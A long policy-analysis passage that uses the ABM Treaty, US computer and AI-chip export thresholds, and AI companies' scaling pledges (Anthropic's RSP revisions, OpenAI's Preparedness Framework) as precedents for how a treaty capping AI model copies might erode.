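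The two governments also had little temptation to break the limit, because the defences of the time worked badly. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit from two sites each to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose to defend a missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut that system down in 1976, according to Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. It was easy for the parties to halve the number of permitted interceptors because neither much wanted the second site.

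The ABM Treaty also limited hedging, which the NPT mostly does not restrict. Neither side could build even a "base" for a nationwide defence. According to the Department of State's analysis, this covered radars built for other purposes if they could support such a defence. Large radars take years to build, so a country that already had them could break out much faster by adding interceptors. New early-warning radars therefore had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they would be little use for defending the interior.

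### Settling doubts in private

The treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet delegations met privately at least twice a year to discuss suspected violations. The commission could not punish anyone. In the mid-1970s American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track long-range missiles during tests, which would have broken the treaty. They raised this in the commission, and the activity soon stopped. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a fuller definition of the tests the treaty prohibited.

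The Soviet government could switch off a radar during missile tests without losing much or admitting anything. The next dispute was over a radar that it would have to demolish.

In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border. In 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and complained about American plans to modernise radars in Greenland and England. The treaty's commission never resolved the matter. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, thought its private meetings helped the Soviet Union hide violations.

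The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Soviets had probably wanted early warning of attacks from the north-east, and had put the station inland because building on the frozen coast would have cost more. Although the radar was clearly visible to satellites, the dispute took six years to settle.

The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without building a forbidden radar of its own, but refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with its radar at Krasnoyarsk. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted the new treaty. A party to a cap on copies could similarly answer a violation by withholding some future benefit, though this works slowly and only if the violator wants the benefit.

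### The broad interpretation

In 1983 President Reagan announced research into a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which came to include lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty nevertheless allowed the United States to develop and test space weapons that used new technology.

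Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument. The treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer took this to mean that Article V covered only the technologies of 1972. He also relied on Agreed Statement D, which was attached to the treaty and reprinted that month in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. Under this statement, the parties would discuss how to limit any future systems "based on other physical principles". Sofaer argued that the drafters would not have needed the statement if Article V already covered such systems.

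On the traditional reading, the word "currently" showed that the list only gave examples, and anything built to stop strategic missiles was an ABM system. Statement D still had a purpose, because Article V did not cover fixed land-based systems. A country could develop a laser for a fixed site on land, but under Statement D it could not deploy it until both sides agreed on limits. The two readings therefore differed over lasers in space.

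| | Traditional reading | Broad interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Laser at a fixed site on land | May develop and test, but not deploy | May develop and test, but not deploy |
| Laser in space | May not develop, test or deploy | May develop and test, but not deploy |

The traditional reading is more convincing. The parties banned space-based and mobile systems partly to reduce "the pressures of technological change", according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. On Sofaer's reading, the ban on developing space weapons would not have covered any new kind that somebody invented. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, also rejected the broad interpretation.

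Within days of McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad interpretation was justified but that the United States would keep its research within the traditional one. Senator Sam Nunn then studied the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the traditional interpretation to the Senate when it asked for approval in 1972, and that Reagan could not change the treaty's meaning alone. Congress refused to pay for tests allowed only under the broad interpretation, and the Clinton administration formally abandoned that interpretation in 1993.

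This attempt at erosion failed mainly because Congress controlled the money. A government without an independent legislature might have succeeded. The lasers were also far from ready, so the United States gave up little by waiting.

### The line between short-range and long-range defences

The treaty limited defences against *strategic* missiles, the long-range kind with which the two countries threatened each other, but not *theatre* defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. It never defined the exact boundary between the two. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States began developing faster and more capable theatre interceptors, and Russia worried that they might stop its strategic missiles too.

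The two governments spent several years looking for a boundary, and they signed agreements in September 1997. Because longer-range missiles arrive faster, the agreements barred both sides from testing a theatre system against a missile that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. A system whose interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second was legal as long as its owner respected those limits. The same limits applied to systems with faster interceptors, but each side would decide for itself whether its system complied with the treaty. Russia was most concerned about these faster systems, so the agreements left much of the dispute open.

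The agreements never took effect. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had also signed them, along with a memorandum that would have made the three countries parties to the treaty as successors to the Soviet Union. Many Republican senators wanted the treaty to end, and some argued that it had died with the Soviet Union. President Clinton needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the agreements and never asked for a vote. The Russian parliament approved them in 2000, and made Russia's acceptance of START II, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, conditional on the United States approving them too. START II never came into force.

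Clinton also asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could put 100 interceptors in Alaska to defend the whole country. The amendment would have been erosion by agreement, like the cartel's price cuts in a boom. Russia refused, which preserved the treaty's ban for two more years, until the United States withdrew and the ban ended entirely. A looser treaty might have survived, but many American opponents of the treaty wanted no limit at all.

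A later test justified the concern about the boundary between defences against shorter-range and intercontinental missiles. In 2020 an American warship used an interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles to destroy a test target resembling an intercontinental one. A cap on copies that exempted small AI models could face the same problem if engineers later made those models do the work of large ones.

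### The case for leaving and the case against

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect six months later. The treaty's exit clause used the same "supreme interests" wording as the NPT's, but did not require a report to the Security Council.

The administration mainly argued that the danger now came from countries outside the treaty. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's defence secretary, had warned that North Korea or Iran could have a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to build one. North Korea fired a rocket over Japan the following month. American officials also pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and argued that Russia was not an enemy. Interceptors had begun to hit targets in tests, and the Pentagon wanted to use ship-borne radars and mobile systems in ways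 the treaty banned. The attacks of 11 September 2001 strengthened the political case for withdrawal, although they involved no missiles.

Some lawyers found the official reasons weak. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans, 2021) describes the objection that the United States could hardly cite the Soviet collapse as an extraordinary event ten years after it happened. Ahlström objected that the notice was too vague about the new threats, and that the treaty was not about the spread of missiles. Evans rightly disagrees with the last point, since missile defences are meant to stop missiles. No government, including Russia's, formally challenged the American right to leave.

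Critics of the decision also doubted that the defence would work. In space, a balloon shaped like a warhead travels the same way as a real warhead, so an attacker could release dozens of them and force the defender to guess which was real. The critics argued that the threat of retaliation would deter North Korea, that the United States could continue most of its testing without breaking the treaty, and that Russia and China would respond with more weapons.

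The administration was right that a missile threat would come from outside the treaty, but North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, later than the commission had feared. The defence has been modest. By the end of that year the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 it could have kept at Grand Forks, and the system had hit its targets in only a little over half of its tests. Leaving the treaty mainly gave the United States the freedom to defend the whole country with whatever technology it chose.

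### What Russia did about it

President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he signed a new treaty with Bush to reduce deployed strategic warheads. On 14 June, the day after the exit, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II. Evans regards this as largely symbolic because START II was not in force. But the announcement did free Russia to keep land-based missiles with several warheads each, which START II would have banned.

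Russia could do little to punish the United States. In 2001 its economy was about 3 per cent the size of the American one at market exchange rates, and it could not afford a new arms race. The compliance condition had changed since 1972. The United States had more to gain from a missile defence, and it had less to lose because Russia, unlike the Soviet Union, could not respond in kind.

In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's response to the American withdrawal. They included a very fast, manoeuvrable glider called Avangard, a long-range torpedo called Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. All three are designed to evade or bypass American interceptors, which supports his explanation.

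Other evidence suggests that the exit was only part of the cause. Soviet engineers began work on gliders in the 1980s in response to Reagan's plans, while the treaty was still in force. Another weapon in the speech, the Sarmat missile, replaced an ageing Soviet model that Russia would have had to replace anyway. The withdrawal also did not produce a quick race in numbers, as Russia's deployed strategic warheads fell from roughly 5,000 in 2002 to 1,444 in February 2018.

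The American exit probably led Russia to give higher priority to weapons that could evade defences, and gave Putin a convenient justification for them. America's forty-four interceptors could not stop Russia's arsenal, but without a treaty Russian planners had to consider how many the United States might have in twenty years. In 2025 President Trump announced a plan for a much larger defence, the Golden Dome, with interceptors in space.

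These weapons appeared long after the decision they were supposed to punish. In the invented example from the first section, breaking the limit brought a gain of 7 and a later loss of 18. If the same yearly loss began only after sixteen years, its present value would be about 3.7, which is less than the gain. A government that expects its rival to take that long to respond has little reason to comply.

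### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

Two more treaties between Washington and Moscow have since ended. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying one, which Russia denied, and left in August 2019. Less than three weeks later it tested a ground-launched missile at a range the treaty had banned. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to its limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after Trump declined Putin's offer that both sides observe the limits for another year. Six days after the expiry, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would still observe them as long as the United States did, according to Newsmax's *Russia Says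 It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026). Russia does not appear to have withdrawn this pledge, but it is voluntary and no inspectors check compliance. In October Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States on the subject, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

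### Third parties and a cap on copies

China was outside all three of these treaties. Both the United States and Russia had complained that the INF Treaty left China free to build the missiles they had given up, and Evans thinks this helps to explain why Russia accepted the treaty's end so readily. RFE/RL reported that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms-control official, rejected the idea of a treaty with only one nuclear rival. But China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have over 5,000. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China's smaller stockpile gives it less reason to accept limits.

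A cap on copies between the United States and China would have the same weakness. Suppose each could run 100,000 copies, and a third country outside the cap went from 10,000 to 90,000. The United States and China might both want a higher cap, even if they still trusted each other. If the newcomer were China's ally, the United States alone might want to leave. The newcomer would refuse a cap that kept it permanently behind, while the other two would be reluctant to let it catch up. The newcomer could also build up faster than a new nuclear power could, because it could download or steal a trained model.

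### New technology and the wording of a cap

The dispute over space lasers could also return in a new form. Suppose a cap covered the kinds of chips listed in an annex, and a company then built a processor that computed with light. Its government could argue that the processor was not a chip under the agreement. Or engineers might combine the work of a hundred copies in one larger system and count it as a single copy.

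Under Agreed Statement D, the parties to the ABM Treaty could spend years discussing a new weapon while engineers were still developing it. A company could start using a new method of running AI models within days, so talks would protect the cap on copying AI only if the parties had to agree before anyone used the method.

That rule would give each party a veto over the other's inventions, including harmless ones that made the permitted copies cheaper to run. Russia had a similar veto over the interceptors in Alaska and used it in 2000. The United States was strong enough to leave the treaty and did so within two years.

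## US export limits on computers and AI chips: a number that kept being revised

American companies need a government licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China, because a computer that forecasts the weather can also help design nuclear weapons. In the 1990s officials used a single number to decide which computers needed a licence. They raised it seven times between 1993 and 2002, and in 2006 they replaced the measure. Since 2022 they have been revising similar numbers for AI chips. A cap on copies that worked by limiting hardware would also depend on such a number.

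### How officials measured a computer

The old measure was *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, sets out the calculation. An exporter worked out how fast each processor could do arithmetic, adjusted that speed for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. Real programs could run much more slowly than this theoretical speed.

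An Intel 386, a common personal computer chip around 1990, managed about 6 MTOPS. In 1992 the Commerce Department counted any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold.

### Seven increases

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Close allies needed no licence, while Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The third tier included Russia, China, India and Israel, and the table gives its thresholds from 1995 onwards. The first two rows give the level that defined a supercomputer, although Russia and China also needed licences for weaker machines at that time.

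| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | Starting level |
| September 1993 | 1,500 | 1,500 | New technology and uses; agreed with Japan |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | A study expected 7,000 to be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Mass-produced servers and workstations |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Faster mass-market processors expected within six months |
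| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Computers of 26,000 expected early in 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Better technology and more foreign supply |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Servers of about 190,000 expected early in 2002 |

Officials nearly always justified the revisions by saying that ordinary computers had caught up with the limit. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) described machines of 6,500 MTOPS or less as uncontrollable because they were so widely sold. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) stated the general principle of setting the limit just above what risky buyers could get elsewhere.

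The limit for a civilian buyer in China rose 27-fold in about six years, from 7,000 to 190,000.

### Technical reasons and commercial pressure

The technical case for raising the limit was strong in 2000. That August the fastest mass-market processor reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100 MTOPS processor by the autumn. Under the 1995 limit, a civilian buyer in China would have needed a licence for a computer with just two of the new chips.

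Buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a *cluster*. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, described clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS using parts that needed no licence. This was two and a half times the limit the president had just announced. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, so it was not a perfect substitute.

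Companies pushed for higher limits from the start. *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a press report from 1993, notes that the government's new levels were exactly the ones industry lobbyists had sought in six weeks of meetings. The United States wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan, the other main producer, would accept only 1,500. The computer industry association CCIA called a later increase "a temporary reprieve" and hoped for more.

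The last increase, in 2002, was the hardest to justify on technical grounds. An industry coalition had asked for it in a letter. In his report to Congress, the president then named ten companies that would soon sell 32-processor servers powerful enough to reach the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the auditors contacted all ten and found only one, Unisys, making such a server. Companies had warned officials that foreign rivals would capture the market, but the market was small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15.

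### What the auditors objected to

A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress by reporting whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. In 2002, GAO found that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

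GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already criticised the Stanford University study behind the 1995 decision for offering no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. It added that nobody had assessed what China or Russia could do with them. The Commerce Department replied that GAO was relying on an outdated Cold War idea of foreign availability. But American exports helped to create that availability, as the government's own arms control agency pointed out, so each increase in the limit could help to justify the next.

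GAO showed that officials had not checked their reasons for raising the limit, but not that a lower limit would have worked. If China could build a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, a limit of 28,000 denied it little computing power. The State Department defended the 2002 increase on these grounds, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded that clusters could not match a purpose-built machine.

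### A new measure in 2006

By 2000, government experts and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS was out of date. It largely left out how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. It also counted simple operations that cheap chips now did for video and sound, which could make a machine appear twice as powerful for scientific work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the previous measure with *weighted teraflops*. A teraflop here means a trillion calculations per second on high-precision numbers. Officials multiplied a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, a specialised kind valuable in weapons research, and by 0.3 if it used ordinary ones. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary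 one above 2.5.

The new formula was better at identifying the computers that worried the government, but the limit still had to rise with the market. Officials had set it at 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters already provided comparable power. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that officials had not documented how they chose the figure. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002 could go to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department answered that listing every military use was impractical when computers lasted only three to six years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit again, following an agreement among exporting countries.

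### AI chips made to fit the rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and had a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

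Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with its connection speed reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold the H800, a similarly limited version of its faster H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, so all chips with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added limits on processing power per square millimetre, to stop companies getting round the rule with many smaller chips. This revision had a clear technical reason, and unlike the changes of the 1990s it made the limit stricter.

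Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the next set of restrictions began. Its limited processing power made it a poor chip for training, but it had more memory than the H100 and could read it faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was good for running copies. A cap that measured only processing power would leave the same gap.

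### The H20 and H200 decisions

The government told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 would need a licence too, citing the risk that China would use it in supercomputers. In July it promised to grant the licences. The chip had not changed, so the reason for the reversal cannot have been technical. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and argued that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

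In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. The H200's processing score is nearly seven times the H20's. Officials argued that the Chinese company Huawei already offered comparable systems, much as earlier officials had argued about foreign computers. But the head of the export bureau had told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

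A January 2026 rule put this into effect. Chips that reached the 4,800 limit still needed a licence for China, but officials would now consider applications for chips scoring below 21,000 case by case instead of presuming refusal. A seller could ship to China no more than half the volume of a product that it sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips first.

China also limited the trade by discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that the United States had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. The company had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

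The United States came closest to capping a country's hardware in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published a rule limiting how much AI computing power most countries could import. The basic allowance for each of these countries equaled about 50,000 H100s through 2027. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

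### How fast a hardware cap would lose its effect

A cap on chips limits copying less as engineers reduce the computing each copy needs, mainly by training smaller models to do what larger ones did and by running models more efficiently.

Most estimates of the speed of this change use prices. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared what developers charged for models that reached the same score on a test. It found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year for leading models.

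Price is a poor guide to what a fixed set of chips can do, because prices also fall when sellers accept lower profits or buy better chips. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at models that anyone can download, where competition leaves less room for high profits, and adjusting for the falling price of hardware. That left an improvement of about 3 times a year from better methods, which is the most relevant figure for a cap on chips.

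Suppose a party's permitted chips can run 10,000 copies today. The table shows how many equally able copies the same chips could run later.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After three years | Share of the chips that would then run 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30,000 | 270,000 | 3.7% |
| 5 times | 50,000 | 1.25 million | 0.8% |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 10 million | 0.1% |

If the cap loosened threefold a year, it would loosen by a factor of 27 in three years. The American limit on computers took about six years to rise that much, and officials had to raise it five times. If the cap counted chips and let a party replace them with chips that were twice as fast, it would allow 540,000 copies after three years.

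These estimates could be too high. Developers may train small models to do well on the tests, so one that matches a more expensive model's score may do worse at real work. The rate could also slow once engineers have found the easiest savings.

A party might also use the improvement to run better models. After three years, it could run 270,000 copies of the old model, or 27,000 copies of a new one that needed ten times as much computing per copy. The cap would still restrict the newest models but would barely restrict today's. How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from copies that reach a certain level of ability or from one side having many more of the best copies than the other.

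To keep the number of equally able copies at 10,000, the parties would have to switch off more than 96 per cent of their chips within three years. Even with a review every year, the number of copies could triple between reviews. The parties could instead agree on a schedule of reductions, but they would have to guess the rate of improvement.

### The EU's threshold for training

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses a number that will become outdated. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike the training limits in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the threshold does not forbid anything.

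Technical progress creates reasons both to raise this threshold and to lower it. As developers use more computing, more models cross the threshold, and companies have a reason to ask for a higher number. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need about 4 × 10²³ in 2027. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models of that ability would have to lower the threshold.

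The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold without a new law, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not one. The threshold is easier to correct than a figure in a treaty because EU members have already given a common institution the power to change it, whereas the United States and China have no such institution.

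### A limit on others and a limit on oneself

Export controls differ from a cap on copies because a government imposes them on other countries. China never agreed to the American limits and had no reason to help them work. The United States could also change its limits on its own, and did so in 2002 while other exporting countries kept theirs at 28,000 MTOPS. Parties to a cap would have agreed to limit themselves, presumably because each wanted the others restrained, and none could lawfully raise the cap alone.

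That would protect a cap from the kind of revision that companies obtained in the 1990s. But a cap on chips allows more and more copies if nobody changes it, so companies that wanted to run them would only have to persuade one government to refuse a reduction. With export limits, companies had to persuade the government to raise the number, because an unchanged limit covers more and more ordinary computers.

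## AI companies' pledges to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable AI models whenever its safety measures fell behind. No law or treaty required this, and the company dropped the promise in February 2026. This is the closest case in AI of a self-imposed limit that became more tempting to break. The promise covered new models, not the number of copies, but by keeping it Anthropic could have lost income and fallen behind rivals, as a party to a cap on copies would.

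### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections against theft and misuse that each level required. If Anthropic was about to reach a level before those protections were ready, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

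Anthropic's pledge originally let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024, sixteen months before dropping the pledge, Anthropic weakened it by considerably broadening this exception. The company might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to admit how large the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

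### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections. It moved stronger ones, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights, to the industry list and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

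An appendix on competitors lists the situations in which Anthropic still promises to act. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival will soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
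| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| At least one of those rivals lacks strong measures | Nothing specific |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

Even the promise in the first row lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The third row describes a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic decides for itself which row applies, much as a state leaving the NPT judges its own reasons. It can also change the policy without advance notice, because it need only publish a new version by the day it takes effect, whereas a state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice.

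Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) appears to be the newest version. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification, and the wording obliges the company only to consider a pause. Later that month Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed internal access to fully unredacted reports, which must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

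The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed most. Before February, Anthropic had two such thresholds, and a model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of a junior researcher. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, which a model would reach if it could achieve two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, so a year at double the pace is equivalent to multiplying it by 81 (nine times nine).

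Anthropic also specified in the July revision that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, keeps overall progress at the old rate. The company has a reasonable argument for this, since it wants to detect runaway acceleration. But the copies would be doing far more of the research than before without crossing the threshold. Anthropic also relies largely on its own judgement to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, whereas American officials had been able to calculate whether a computer exceeded their limit.

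### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely. Anthropic abandoned a limit because of a temptation it expected to face later, like the parties in the first section's example of a cap that unravels early.

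Whether a lone pause does harm depends on how many of the company's customers go to rivals. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one's models are twice as risky as the other's. If the more careful developer pauses and its rival takes all its customers, the total risk rises by a third. If the rival takes half of them, the total stays the same, and if it takes fewer, the total falls. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of this kind with the policy. The example ignores any effect on the speed of the race. It also assumes that the company considering a pause is the more careful one, and every company is inclined to believe that about itself.

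Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force the company into very expensive measures or a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. If the company couldn't provide the protections in time, it could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and play down the risk, or drop the promise openly, and they prefer the third option. They still see a real loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act, while a report admitting that risks are too high will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies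 will retreat from their own pledges without adopting the new risk reports.

### The charge of a broken promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its commitments. He argues that it still broke a promise, and that people should trust it less as a result. As evidence, he cites what employees had told outsiders. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, once insisted to a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People decided whether to support or work for Anthropic partly on that understanding.

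Anthropic's defenders can answer the charge that it breached the policy by pointing out that the text always allowed for revision. That doesn't address the charge that the company benefited from people believing the policy was more binding than its text supported. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it.

Mowshowitz also claims that Anthropic is now willing to cross danger thresholds before any rival does. This is accurate where Anthropic's lead is narrow, but the appendix requires it to delay where it has a clear lead. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

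The damage he describes matters for a cap on copies because the parties to the cap would have to rely on each other's word between inspections. Williams and Freund found that some people had already lost confidence in Anthropic's other commitments.

### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

OpenAI had made its own requirements conditional ten months earlier, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The company reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

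That last condition limits how far standards can fall. Say OpenAI's safeguards score 10 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 4. OpenAI could drop to 5, but not to 3. If the rival had adopted the same rule, it could not then weaken its own safeguards, because OpenAI's would still be stronger. The least careful company outside the arrangement would therefore set the lower limit for everyone else. Anthropic's appendix has no such limit, though the company has separately promised to keep its existing protections.

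### Revenue and rivals

The companies loosened their commitments as their income rose steeply.

| Date | What happened | Annualised revenue around that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause | Anthropic: about $100 million by the end of the year |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its provision | OpenAI: $6 billion in 2024, over $20 billion in 2025 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise | Anthropic: growing at a rate of about 80-fold a year in the first quarter |
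| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Anthropic: over $65 billion by the end of July |

The figures for Anthropic in 2023 and early 2026 come from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the July 2026 figure comes from a single unnamed source quoted by Reuters. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, and Chinese models as generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

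Anthropic openly gives competition as its reason for the change, so that cause is largely undisputed. The dates do not show that revenue was also a cause, because income, capability and rivalry all grew together and any of them could have produced the same sequence. The promised protections had also become harder to provide. Karnofsky claims that no company can yet meet the highest security standard. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had expected better conditions for regulation and coordination by this point.

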